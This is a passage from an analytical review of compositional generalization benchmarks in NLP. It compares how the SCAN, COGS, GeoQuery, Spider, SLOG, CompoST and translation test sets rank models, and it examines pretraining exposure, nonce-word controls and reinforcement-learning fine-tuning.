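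Sun and colleagues tested two pretrained models (T5 and BART), a Transformer and two LSTMs without pretraining, and Neural-BTG, which adds a grammar-based parser to a neural network and is the only one of the six designed for compositional generalization. One of the LSTMs reads the input in one direction and the other in both. These are the models' average accuracies on three of the splits:

| Model | GeoQuery, template | Spider, template | SCAN, MCD1 |
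|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 91.0 | 39.6 | 24.6 |
| BART | 77.1 | 21.6 | 0.4 |
| Transformer | 56.7 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| LSTM, both directions | 55.9 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| Neural-BTG | 53.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| LSTM, one direction | 46.5 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Scores on Spider are far lower than on GeoQuery, but the models rank in the same order, so all 15 pairs of models agree and τ is 1. T5 also ranks first on SCAN's MCD1 split, so its five pairs agree with GeoQuery. Two more pairs agree because the bidirectional LSTM ranks above Neural-BTG and the other LSTM on both benchmarks. The other eight pairs disagree, four of them because BART falls from second place on GeoQuery to last on MCD1. So τ is (7 − 8)/15, or −0.07.

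Sun and colleagues themselves report 0.74 and 0.02 for these two comparisons. They trained each LSTM five times and every other model three times, with different random seeds. They do not state how they combined the runs, but their calculation must use the individual runs somehow, because otherwise a split would always have a concurrence of 1 with itself, and they report an average of 0.76. On GeoQuery's template split, the averages for the Transformer, Neural-BTG and the better LSTM are within about three points of one another, while the standard deviation between runs is 4 to 7 points, so single runs will often put these models in a different order. If one picks a run of each model at random and assumes that scores are normally distributed, the published averages and standard deviations imply a τ of about 0.75 for GeoQuery and Spider. This is close to 0.74, so variation between runs probably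 explains Sun and colleagues' figure.

### Agreement across 18 splits

The full comparison covers two test sets from COGS, eight splits of SCAN and four each of GeoQuery and Spider, giving 153 pairs of splits. Average concurrence was 0.22, so two splits disagreed on which model was better for an average of 39% of model pairs. Rankings from the same split with different seeds disagreed for 12% of model pairs.

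| Splits compared | Number of pairs | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 28 | 0.54 |
| Both synthetic | 45 | 0.22 |
| One of each | 80 | 0.19 |

(The three group means imply an overall mean of about 0.26, slightly higher than the published 0.22.)

Liu and colleagues had treated values above 0.8 as high. Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 because even a split's agreement with itself averaged less than 0.8. Only ten of the 153 pairs reached 0.7. Seven of those paired two natural splits, two paired SCAN with Spider, and one paired two SCAN splits.

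Sun and colleagues conclude that agreement between splits depends more on the source of the data than on the splitting rule. Splits made by the same rule from different data had an average concurrence of 0.32, compared with 0.38 for different splits of the same dataset. If agreement were low because the splits test different kinds of generalization, such as producing long outputs or handling unfamiliar combinations of words, splits made by the same rule should agree even when the data differ.

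The length splits allow a clearer comparison because all four datasets have one (Sun and colleagues made the one for COGS). Concurrence averaged 0.16 across the six pairs of datasets. It was 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery, 0.26 for COGS and Spider, and 0.23 for GeoQuery and Spider. The three pairs that included SCAN had values between −0.09 and 0.01, so rankings on SCAN's length split were almost no help in predicting which model would handle long database queries best.

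The difference between 0.38 and 0.32 is small, and the first figure combines datasets that vary widely. Averaging the published values for each dataset separately gives about 0.66 for the splits of GeoQuery, 0.51 for those of Spider and 0.22 for those of SCAN. Within SCAN, the length split and the three MCD splits agree fairly well, at 0.58 on average, but the random split is nearly unrelated to the rest. The splits of SCAN therefore do not all measure the same thing, and results on some may transfer where results on others do not.

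### COGS compared with SCAN

The group averages seem to show a divide between synthetic and natural data. Some of the natural pairs consist of two splits of the same dataset, which share a vocabulary and output format, but this matters little, since the 16 pairs that match a split of GeoQuery with one of Spider still average about 0.51.

The results for COGS are a bigger problem for this interpretation. Rules generate all of its sentences, yet its average concurrence with the eight natural splits is about 0.50, almost the same as the concurrence between GeoQuery and Spider. SCAN's average is only about 0.11, and because SCAN accounts for 64 of the 80 mixed pairs, it is the main reason their average is low. Sun and colleagues likewise found that rankings on COGS best predicted those on the other datasets, with an average of 0.36.

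This fits Kim and Linzen's original complaint that SCAN covers too little of English. But COGS also resembles GeoQuery and Spider in its task. In all three, a model converts an English sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, and the two natural datasets consist of questions to databases. Because the study had no natural dataset with a different task, such as translation, it can't separate the effect of natural wording from that of a shared task.

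Sun and colleagues examined the role of the task by adding NACS, the reversed version of SCAN. SCAN and NACS agreed surprisingly little, except on the length splits, where their concurrence was 0.73. BART got 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split and 67.6% on the NACS version, while T5 got about 95% on both. A model's rank can therefore depend heavily on what it has to write, even when the combinations being tested are the same.

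Pretraining could account for much of the agreement between COGS and the natural datasets. The two pretrained models, T5 and BART, are the top two models on COGS, on every split of GeoQuery and on two of Spider's four splits. They aren't clearly the top two on any split of SCAN. Eight of the 15 pairs of models pair a pretrained model with one that isn't. If the pretrained model wins all eight on both benchmarks, and the order is otherwise random, the expected τ is 8/15, or 0.53. Agreement of about 0.5 may therefore mean only that pretraining helps on both benchmarks. It could help for reasons other than composition, such as familiarity with the words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words with nonce words, the pretrained models' scores fell sharply.

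### What six models can show

Six models are too few for a single value of τ to mean much. For two unrelated rankings of n models without ties, the variance of τ is

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

With six models the variance is 34/270, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35. There are 720 ways to order six models, and 20 of them differ from a given order on at most two pairs, which is what a τ above 0.7 requires. Two unrelated rankings would therefore pass the threshold 2.8% of the time. Among 153 pairs of splits, about four would do so by luck, compared with the ten that did. (The individual runs in Sun and colleagues' calculation would change these numbers somewhat.)

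Averages over many pairs of splits are steadier, but they all depend on the same six models. BART alone causes much of the disagreement between SCAN and GeoQuery, and replacing it with another pretrained model could change dozens of values at once. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this problem in general language model benchmarks and found that with small sets of models, the standard deviation of τ across sets approached 0.25. They recommend choosing at least ten models at random. Benchmarks also agreed less on models of similar strength, so a single figure can overstate how well they agree on the best few.

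High concurrence values can also be misleading. One of the ten highest was 0.76, between SCAN's template split and Spider's random split. Average scores on the two splits put all six models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that a synthetic test can predict results on natural questions. On the SCAN split, T5 scored 34.3% and the other five models scored between 0 and 1.1%, so the order of those five rests on differences of a few tenths of a point. Sun and colleagues found no relation between a split's average accuracy and its concurrence (a correlation of 0.026). That makes a general effect of difficulty unlikely, but it doesn't show that the ranking on this SCAN split is meaningful.

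Some models also lost points for reasons that had little to do with composition. Neural-BTG confused left with right, so it got only 12.3% on SCAN's random split, where every other model got at least 94.9%. It made the same mistake on a harder split. T5 at first scored zero on all of COGS because it put spaces in the wrong places. When Sun and colleagues ignored these spacing errors, T5 moved from last place to first on the generalization set. Rankings on a compositional split therefore partly reflect how well each model handles the output format.

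The choice of models may even have made the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do. Sun and colleagues left out the specialised systems that solve SCAN because they considered them too narrow. Including NQG, which solves SCAN but fails on Spider, would probably have lowered the concurrence between SCAN and Spider.

### Generated tests that agree with human-written ones

Liu and colleagues found evidence for the opposite in question answering. They trained 20 kinds of model, published between 2016 and 2020, on 32 benchmarks in which the model answers a question with a stretch of words from a given passage. Six benchmarks with questions written by people ranked the models very similarly (τ from 0.69 to 0.94, with an average of 0.84), even though one of the six concentrates on arithmetic and another on combining several facts.

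They then tried program-generated benchmarks. The least artificial kind takes real text and deletes a word, which the model has to find elsewhere in the passage. Five benchmarks of this kind had concurrences of 0.79 to 0.88 with SQuAD, a widely used set of human-written questions about Wikipedia articles.

The bAbI tasks are much more like SCAN. A program simulates a small world of people and objects, then generates simple sentences describing it and questions about it, such as which room Mary is in. The tasks had low concurrence with the human-written benchmarks. On most of them, each model either got nearly everything right or did little better than guessing, so there were few meaningful differences to compare. With ten times as much training data, nearly every model solved nearly every task.

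Liu and colleagues built two synthetic benchmarks to find out what such a benchmark needs in order to rank models as human-written ones do. In one of them, FuzzySyntheticQA, each passage is 150 randomly drawn words with no grammar. A program makes the question from the words around the answer by replacing some with related words, dropping others and slightly shuffling the rest. The model has to find the part of the passage that roughly matches the question. Although its text is meaningless, FuzzySyntheticQA ranked models without pretraining much as SQuAD did. Agreement was much lower for pretrained models, because pretraining did not help with the task. It remained low when the passages came from Wikipedia, with a τ of −0.19 for the pretrained models.

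The other benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, joins facts from Wikidata, a public database, written as fragments such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". Each question repeats one fact with an element missing. Often it also uses another name for a person, reverses the relation ("employer" becomes "employee") or replaces a name with a category, such as "space agency" for NASA. Rankings on this benchmark agreed well with those on SQuAD for both groups of models. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every model scored nearly perfectly and the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

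They conclude that a generated benchmark ranks models as human-written ones do only if it requires an ability that also helps on those, such as recognising a paraphrase. A benchmark does not need natural sentences for this, and in the experiment with Wikipedia passages, natural sentences were not enough. This account also fits the results for SCAN and COGS. SCAN has no paraphrases, and its grammar has little in common with that of a database question, whereas COGS requires a model to work out who did what to whom in an English sentence.

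### Why the two studies differ

Liu and colleagues' figures are more reliable because their study compared more models. With 20 models, the standard deviation of τ for unrelated rankings is 0.16, less than half of what it is with six. Pretraining cannot account for all of the agreement. Half of the 20 models were pretrained, and if these always ranked above the others but the order was otherwise random, the expected τ would be 0.53, well below the observed 0.84. Liu and colleagues also found high agreement among the human-written benchmarks when they analyzed the pretrained models and the other models separately.

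The tests in that study were also more alike. Every model had to select words from a passage, and most had been developed with SQuAD in mind. Sun and colleagues' models had to write actions, logical forms and two kinds of database query, so they could fail for many more incidental reasons.

Another difference is that Liu and colleagues used only ordinary splits, whose training and test examples come from the same source and resemble each other, while most of Sun and colleagues' splits are designed to withhold something from training. The altered versions of COGS showed that what a network learns in that situation can depend on chance. The average concurrence of 0.76 between a split and itself shows the same instability, and two benchmarks can't be expected to agree with each other much better than each agrees with itself.

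More recent evidence suggests that agreement between benchmarks also depends on how models are prepared for each test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as released, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52. When they first trained every model on examples from the benchmark in question, it rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. They attribute this to differences in how much material resembling each test the released models had already seen. Liu and colleagues trained every model on every benchmark, which may partly explain their high figures. Sun and colleagues did so as well, but the training half of a compositional split can't prepare all models equally for the combinations it leaves out, because a pretrained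 model may have seen those combinations elsewhere.

### Agreement without composition

If two benchmarks rank models alike, they may both be measuring general strength, since current models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, which covers 17 benchmarks, the median Spearman correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between those in different categories. (Spearman correlations are based on ranks, as τ is, but the two are not directly comparable.) Liu and colleagues' arithmetic benchmark also ranked models much as their other benchmarks did, although the others do not test arithmetic.

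If tests of compositional generalization measure the same ability, they should agree with one another more than they agree with ordinary tests. Several of Sun and colleagues' results don't fit this expectation. The template splits of GeoQuery and Spider, two datasets of database questions, rank models with a concurrence of 0.74, but GeoQuery's ordinary split agrees more closely with Spider's template split, at 0.84. On COGS, the ordinary test and the generalization set rank the six models in the same order, apart from a tie for first place. The natural datasets do, however, agree with each other more than they agree with SCAN.

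## Pretrained language models on synthetic tests

SCAN and COGS were built for models trained only on the benchmark's examples. But pretrained models are first trained on a huge collection of general text, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the benchmark. The COGS training set, for example, uses "hedgehog" only as a subject, but the web pages T5 was pretrained on almost certainly use it as an object too. If T5 then handles "The baby liked the hedgehog" correctly, it may be relying on text that the split was supposed to withhold.

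*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this to an experiment with invented words. A child hears "This is a wug. Now there are two of them", and has to supply the plural. If the word were "slug", a correct answer would not be evidence that the child knows a general rule, because the child might remember hearing "slugs".

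The same doubt applies to models that match images with text. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on synthetic data fell steadily as fewer of the tested pairings appeared in training.

### Nonce words in COGS

Kim and colleagues replaced the 21 withheld words in COGS with nonce words, in both the sentences and the logical forms. They made the nonce words in two ways.

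In one approach, Kim and colleagues made up strings by drawing letters at random ("dvalcxw") or by alternating consonants and vowels ("bahufowu"). The short strings had 7 to 14 letters and the long ones 15 to 29. They searched T5's pretraining corpus to make sure it contained none of the strings. T5 processes each string as a series of shorter pieces that are already in its vocabulary.

The other way was to add new tokens to T5's vocabulary, each with its own embedding. Each embedding started as random numbers, an average of the existing embeddings, or an existing embedding that T5 had never used. The table gives T5's accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

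| Form of the withheld words | Whole generalization set | Lexical cases, new position | Same words, familiar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Long random strings | 68.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| Short random strings | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Long pronounceable strings | 69.0 | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Short pronounceable strings | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
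| New tokens, averaged embeddings | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| New tokens, spare embeddings | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

Scores on the whole set fell by 14 to 19 points with strings and by 51 to 77 points with new tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

The last column helps to show whether the fall could come from the unfamiliar words themselves or from their new positions. It covers 12,000 extra sentences that use each withheld word in the same position as in training, so "bahufowu" stays a subject if it was one before.

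With the new tokens, accuracy was 31 to 43 points lower in new positions than in familiar ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the tokens' unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the fall. About 97% of the model's answers to the lexical cases contained at least one new token, so the model hadn't simply failed to write them.

With the strings, however, T5 was as accurate in new positions as in familiar ones, or slightly more accurate, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss. The comparison is rough because the sentences in the two columns differ in other ways, but it suggests that T5 had trouble with the strings themselves rather than with moving them to a new position. The drop of 14 to 19 points is therefore weak evidence that the original score came from remembered sentences.

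It is also unclear what tests with new tokens measure. Kim and colleagues repeated that experiment with a smaller T5 and varied the amount of pretraining. The model scored 74.9% without pretraining and 27.9% when fully pretrained, but the scores in between did not fall steadily. They dropped to 51.6% after 50 million tokens of Wikipedia, rose to 78.7% after 100 million, and were still 72.2% after a billion. The gap between new and familiar positions was at most 8 points in all of these models, compared with 48 in the fully pretrained one, which had seen a trillion tokens from a different corpus. Perhaps long pretraining organises a network around its existing embeddings, so that a new token doesn't behave like a noun even after the network has learned to output it. That weakness would be different from an inability to compose.

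### Gains without English

If pretraining helped only by exposing a model to the withheld English words, pretraining on other material should not help. Orhan (2021) had tested this a year earlier in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, by taking models with very different pretraining and fine-tuning them on SCAN and COGS.

| Model | Pretraining data | COGS | SCAN, "jump" |
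|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | none | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| T5 | mostly English | 83.3 | 93.6 |
| Multilingual T5 | 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4 | 9.7 |
| CodeT5 | mostly program code | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| Protein T5 | protein sequences | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Marian | none | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| Marian | German–French translation | 83.4 | 62.7 |

On COGS, pretraining on German and French helped as much as pretraining on English, even though the Marian model is very unlikely to have seen "hedgehog" as an object, so much of the benefit must come from something more general than knowing the test words. On SCAN's "jump" split, the model pretrained mainly on English did far better than the multilingual and code models, as expected if exposure to the verb matters. But Marian gained 60 points without any English pretraining, so exposure is not the whole explanation on SCAN either.

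### Nonce words in GeoQuery and SCAN

Sun and colleagues extended the string test to SCAN's "turn left" split and to the ordinary and TMCD splits of GeoQuery. They replaced words with strings of similar length, again either random or alternating between consonants and vowels. Scores dropped sharply for the pretrained models but not for those without pretraining.

"River" is as new as "bahufowu" to a network without pretraining, so the strings can't have made the task harder in general. They removed an advantage that only the pretrained models had, and part of that advantage has little to do with composition. GeoQuery's queries contain English words such as `river` and `largest`, and a model that knows these words can guess how a question corresponds to its query. The ordinary split doesn't withhold any combinations, so a lower score there reflects the loss of this kind of help.

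The strings also changed how the models ranked. Concurrence between an original split and its altered version was between 0.54 and 0.69 on GeoQuery but below 0.3 on SCAN. A comparison of pretrained and untrained models on SCAN could therefore lead to a different conclusion if only the vocabulary changed.

### Structures the model already knows

Researchers can't replace a withheld structure as easily as a withheld word. Kim and colleagues note that to keep three nested prepositional phrases out of T5's training, researchers would have to remove every sentence containing them from its pretraining text and train the model again.

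Yet familiarity with English structures seems to have helped T5 little. Pretraining raised its accuracy on the lexical cases in COGS from 51% to 96%, but on the structural cases only from 0% to 5%. Larger versions of T5 stayed below 1% on the structural cases. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites similar figures for other models, near 90% on lexical cases and near 0% on structural ones. With a simpler notation for the logical forms, such models exceeded 95% on the lexical cases but reached only about 10% on the structural ones.

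Subjects like "the cake on the table" are common in ordinary English, so a lack of exposure can't explain these failures. T5 may have learned the structure in English without connecting it to a notation that first appears in fine-tuning.

### Scores of newer models

The best-known success on SCAN came from least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. With this method, a language model breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, using each answer in the next step. For "jump around left twice", it would first work out "jump left", then "jump around left", then the whole command. This method achieved the near-perfect scores that Mannekote reports. The prompt shows the model how to break down a command, which is much of what SCAN was meant to test.

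Fine-tuned models that write the whole answer at once do much worse, even when they are newer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), both from 2024. On SCAN's length split, Llama scored 11.9% and Qwen 18.4%, less than the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni got from a recurrent network in 2017. On COGS they scored 81.1% and 82.1%, but because most COGS cases are lexical, a model could reach these totals while failing almost all the structural cases.

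SLOG, which tests only structure, gives a clearer picture. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists the earlier results by category. These are some of the scores for fine-tuned T5 and LLaMA and for a Transformer without pretraining.

| SLOG category | T5 | LLaMA | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That" clauses nested 3 deep | 60.9 | 98.1 | 55.2 |
| "That" clauses nested 5–12 deep | 5.3 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
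| Center embedding, 3 deep | 64.1 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| Center embedding, 5–12 deep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject with prepositional phrase | 0.8 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| All 17 categories | 40.6 | 40.1 | 27.1 |

Pretraining helps most with center embedding at a depth of three. It hardly helps at depths of five or more, where people also struggle, so those failures matter less for ordinary English. The low scores on subjects with prepositional phrases are more worrying because such subjects are common.

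Wei's own system combines a frozen BERT with a small network that learns local rules for combining phrases. It scored 67.3% overall and 41.4% on questions that contain a modified noun phrase. The category score can mislead because it looks like partial success. When Wei sorted the 1,000 questions by grammatical pattern, the system had answered every question correctly in six patterns and every question incorrectly in the other four.

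### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fu and Liu's main question was whether reinforcement learning improves on ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of the correct answer. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each training question, and a program gives each answer a reward. If the rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an answer with reward r counts as

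(r − μ) / σ

Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The simplest reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Fu and Liu first trained each model with supervision, because reinforcement learning from the start was unstable. The table gives accuracy with supervised fine-tuning and the gain in percentage points from reinforcement learning with the simplest reward.

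| Test | Llama, supervised | Gain | Qwen, supervised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 6.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 2.5 | 78.1 | 1.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 2.8 | 82.1 | 1.1 |
| CFQ, mean of three splits | 81.1 | 2.0 | 78.7 | 1.8 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 2.1 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 2.7 | 28.2 | 3.9 |

Both models improved on every test, synthetic and human-written, but the sizes of the gains on the two kinds of data match less well. A more detailed reward, which also gives credit for the right symbols and the right pattern, raised Llama by 11.6 points on SCAN's length split but by only 3.0 on GeoQuery's. Qwen gained more on GeoQuery (5.6 points) than on SCAN (3.4). Many of the other gains are only one or two points, which is little on GeoQuery's small test sets, and GeoQuery is the only human-written dataset in the comparison.

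The synthetic length test would also have been a poor guide for choosing a model. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 6.5 points higher than Llama on SCAN's length split but 15 points lower on GeoQuery's.

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made the models choose better among answers they could already produce. With one attempt per command on SCAN's length split, Fu and Liu's supervised version of Llama answered 11.0% of commands correctly, and the best reinforcement-learning version answered 23.9%. With ten attempts, the supervised version found the correct answer for 23.8% of commands and the reinforcement-learning version for 24.4%. The supervised models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery also contained more fragments that were frequent in the training data, so reinforcement learning partly corrected a tendency to copy familiar patterns.

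### Checking that the parts are known

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) addresses the problem of prior knowledge by making sure that the model has seen every part of a question before it has to answer the whole, rather than by making the words unfamiliar. The model has to write database queries to answer questions about facts in DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia. One question is who is both married to a child of Marian Shields Robinson and a parent of Malia Obama.

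Two simpler questions together cover everything this question requires: who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson, and who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama? Schmidt and colleagues generated the questions from a graph of linked facts, so they could list all the smaller questions inside each large one and choose which to include in training. The easy version includes smaller questions with up to 75% of the links in the full question, the medium version up to 50%, and the hard version up to 25%, or at least two links.

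The models were scored by F1, which is 1 if a query returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them. The best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.45 on the easy version, 0.26 on the medium one and 0.09 on the hard one, though it scored at least 0.92 on the training questions for each version. Prompting with worked examples gave less than 0.1 on all three.

A model might fail because it doesn't know DBpedia's names for relations such as "spouse", so Schmidt and colleagues also put the necessary smaller questions, with their queries, directly into the prompt. The best scores with this help were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51, far below what one would expect if the models could reliably combine the parts they were given.

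Pretraining exposure is less of a problem for this result than for a success on COGS, since seeing similar questions in pretraining should only have raised the scores. The more serious objection is that the test questions are also the largest. A model that occasionally makes a mistake at each step will fail more often on a question with nine links than on one with two, even if it combines the links correctly. The models date from 2024, and the questions are artificial, with little variation in wording. CompoST is a better-controlled synthetic test, but it is still unclear whether its results hold for questions that people ask.

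### Training on synthetic tasks

Researchers have also studied whether training on synthetic tasks makes a model better at natural ones. This is a separate question from whether a synthetic benchmark is valid, because a dataset could be excellent for training and still rank models badly.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on rule-generated problems about fictional worlds, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Other training sets contained arithmetic stories, family trees, and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. The training clearly improved the models' performance on real multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages of text.

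All four training sets helped on all five test sets. Training on the questions about fictional people raised the F1 of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, by 56% to 131%. The model can't have learned any useful facts from these questions. Rewarding the required answer format alone did little for this model, so learning the format doesn't explain its improvement either. In another model, the format reward accounted for much of the gain. Training on real questions still worked better than training on any of the synthetic sets.

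He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much weaker transfer to natural language. They trained models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting numbers into a search tree, and then gave them the same kind of problem told as a story, such as patients calling to book appointments or spaceships travelling between planets through tunnels. On these stories, the trained models were only modestly more accurate than the original model.

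The two results are compatible. Kabra and colleagues' models practised following a chain of facts given in a text, and the real questions required the same skill. The stories in He and colleagues' study also required models to work out what formal problem each story described, a step the training never included. But similarity between tasks can't be the only factor, because Kabra and colleagues' arithmetic stories also helped with questions about Wikipedia articles.

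He and colleagues also found that training models on single operations did not reliably teach them to carry out several in a row, while training on sequences improved both skills. One reason is that errors add up. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the probability of at least one error in T steps can be as high as Tε, so a 1% error rate per step can mean failure on up to 20% of 20-step problems. The same asymmetry appeared in a small experiment in which a model had to turn requests into calls to software tools. The explanation from the formal task seems to apply to this more practical one, even though training on formal tasks helped little with the stories.

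One comparison by Kabra and colleagues bears on whether a synthetic test is valid. They trained two models on the arithmetic problems, using supervised or reinforcement learning, and tested them on new arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA, a set of real multi-hop questions.

| Model and training | Arithmetic, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, supervised | 77.4 | 0.40 |
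| 0.6 billion parameters, reinforcement | 64.5 | 0.48 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, supervised | 77.4 | 0.58 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reinforcement | 85.3 | 0.67 |

The two supervised models are tied on the synthetic test but far apart on the real questions. The arithmetic problems were useful for training, but using scores on them to choose the smaller model's training method would have meant choosing supervised training, which is the worse choice for HotpotQA.

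## Compositional tests built from natural corpora

Scores on rule-generated problems may not predict how well a model handles real text, so some researchers build compositional tests from natural corpora instead. Some train a model on real text and write controlled sentences to test it. Others split a corpus so that the test sentences contain combinations missing from the training sentences. Most of this work is on machine translation, because large collections of translated text already exist.

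### New phrases in familiar sentences

In January 2021, a popular web translation engine translated "James breaks his promise" correctly into Chinese but turned "Taylor breaks his promise" into the Chinese for "Taylor keeps his promise". In *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue that good translation systems still fail on new combinations of ordinary words. To measure how often this happens, they built an English–Chinese dataset called CoGnition.

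The training sentences come from short stories about daily life. Li and colleagues wanted to exclude difficulties other than composition, so they kept only sentences of up to 20 words, all among the 2,000 most frequent. Translators then corrected a machine translation of each sentence and kept the wording literal. This produced 196,246 training pairs.

The test combines frequent words and short modifiers into 2,160 phrases, such as "liked the building" and "every smart lawyer at the store". Fewer than 1% of these phrases occur in the training data. Each phrase replaces a phrase of the same type in five training sentences, which gives 10,800 test sentences. Expert translators judged that a Transformer trained on CoGnition mistranslated the inserted phrase in 27.3% of these sentences.

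The model mistranslated 61.6% of the phrases in at least one of the five sentences. If errors depended only on the phrase, this figure would equal the per-sentence error rate of 27.3%. If errors were independent across sentences, it would be 1 − 0.727⁵, or about 80%. The surrounding sentence therefore strongly affects whether the model can translate a phrase, although some phrases are harder than others.

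The model made more errors on longer phrases. The error rate was 4.5% for a determiner and a noun, and 36.6% for the longest phrases, such as "taking every special chair he liked". Adding an adjective raised the rate by less than 3 points, but adding a modifier after the noun, such as "he liked" or "on the floor", raised it by almost 20. Chinese puts such modifiers before the noun, so the model has to reorder the phrase. COGS shows a similar gap between lexical and structural cases, but the cause is probably different, since the stories contain plenty of nouns with modifiers.

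A model that gets 73% of new phrases right does much better than the Transformers that nearly always failed on SCAN's "jump" split. The weakness is still present in natural data but is milder, as it was with the French adjectives and nouns that Chaabouni and colleagues withheld.

CoGnition's test sentences are less natural than its training sentences. In one, somebody became sick from eating all of the peanut butter "on the ball". The model translated the phrase as "on the field", which makes more sense but counts as an error. A translation model that uses context to find a plausible reading will lose points on sentences like this.

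### Consistency in translation

In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch on up to 69 million unaltered sentence pairs, which included the metaphors and words with several meanings that Li and colleagues had tried to exclude. They then adapted three of the tests that Hupkes and colleagues had designed for the artificial language PCFG SET.

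In a corpus of this size, it is hard to know which combinations are new. Dankers and colleagues found that two standard test sets they had planned to use were almost entirely contained in the training data. Exact-match accuracy is also unsuitable because a sentence has many correct translations. They therefore measured consistency, meaning whether the translation of one part of the input stays the same when another part changes.

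The systematicity test changes sentences in two ways. One is to replace a noun in the subject, for example turning "The poet criticises the king" into "The child criticises the king". The Dutch translations should differ only in that noun and perhaps its article. The other is to replace the first of two sentences joined by "and", which should leave the translation of the second unchanged.

The substitutivity test uses 20 pairs of British and American terms, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant" or "doughnut" and "donut". Swapping one for the other should leave the whole translation unchanged.

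The table gives the percentage of consistent translations for models trained on different numbers of sentence pairs. Some test sentences come from simple templates and others from the corpus. In the rows for joined sentences, only the source of the second sentence varies, since the first always comes from a template.

| Change | Test sentences | 1 million | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
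| Subject noun | templates | 73 | 84 | 84 |
| Subject noun | templates filled with corpus phrases | 63 | 66 | 64 |
| First of two joined sentences | templates | 53 | 76 | 82 |
| First of two joined sentences | corpus | 25 | 39 | 47 |
| Synonym | templates | 49 | 67 | 76 |
| Synonym | corpus | 37 | 52 | 63 |

Models trained on more data were generally more consistent. Dankers and colleagues find this an unsatisfying route to compositionality, because compositionality should let a learner learn from few examples.

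The table also compares the same models on artificial and natural test sentences. On joined sentences, the best model was consistent 82% of the time with templates but only 47% with sentences from the corpus. The template sentences made the models look much more stable than they are on real text, although the three models ranked in the same order on both. Length probably explains part of the difference, since the template sentences average 9 tokens and the corpus sentences 16, and a longer sentence gives a model more places to change its wording.

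Inconsistent translations are not always wrong. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the differences were errors in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, and 16% reflected different readings of an ambiguous sentence. The rest were formatting differences. In the substitutivity test, only 24% of the differences involved the synonyms themselves. The others were in the translations of the surrounding words, which had not changed in the source. In sentences about a king who eats a doughnut, the models occasionally translated "doughnut" as "ezel", which means "donkey".

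For the third test, Dankers and colleagues chose 20 English idioms that each occur at least 200 times in the corpus. In the models' translations of each idiom, they looked for a Dutch word that reveals a literal translation. For "by heart", this word is "hart" ("heart"), because the correct Dutch expression is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"). They checked the models at ten points during training.

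At first, the translations contained little except common Dutch words. The models then went through a phase of translating idioms literally before they began to learn the correct expressions. For the model with the most data, the rate of literal translation in corpus sentences peaked at 90% for "by heart" and 11% for "come to terms with". The average peak over all 20 idioms was 68%. Hupkes and colleagues had seen the same sequence when they added exceptions to PCFG SET, so this finding about how networks learn carried over from an artificial language to a natural one.

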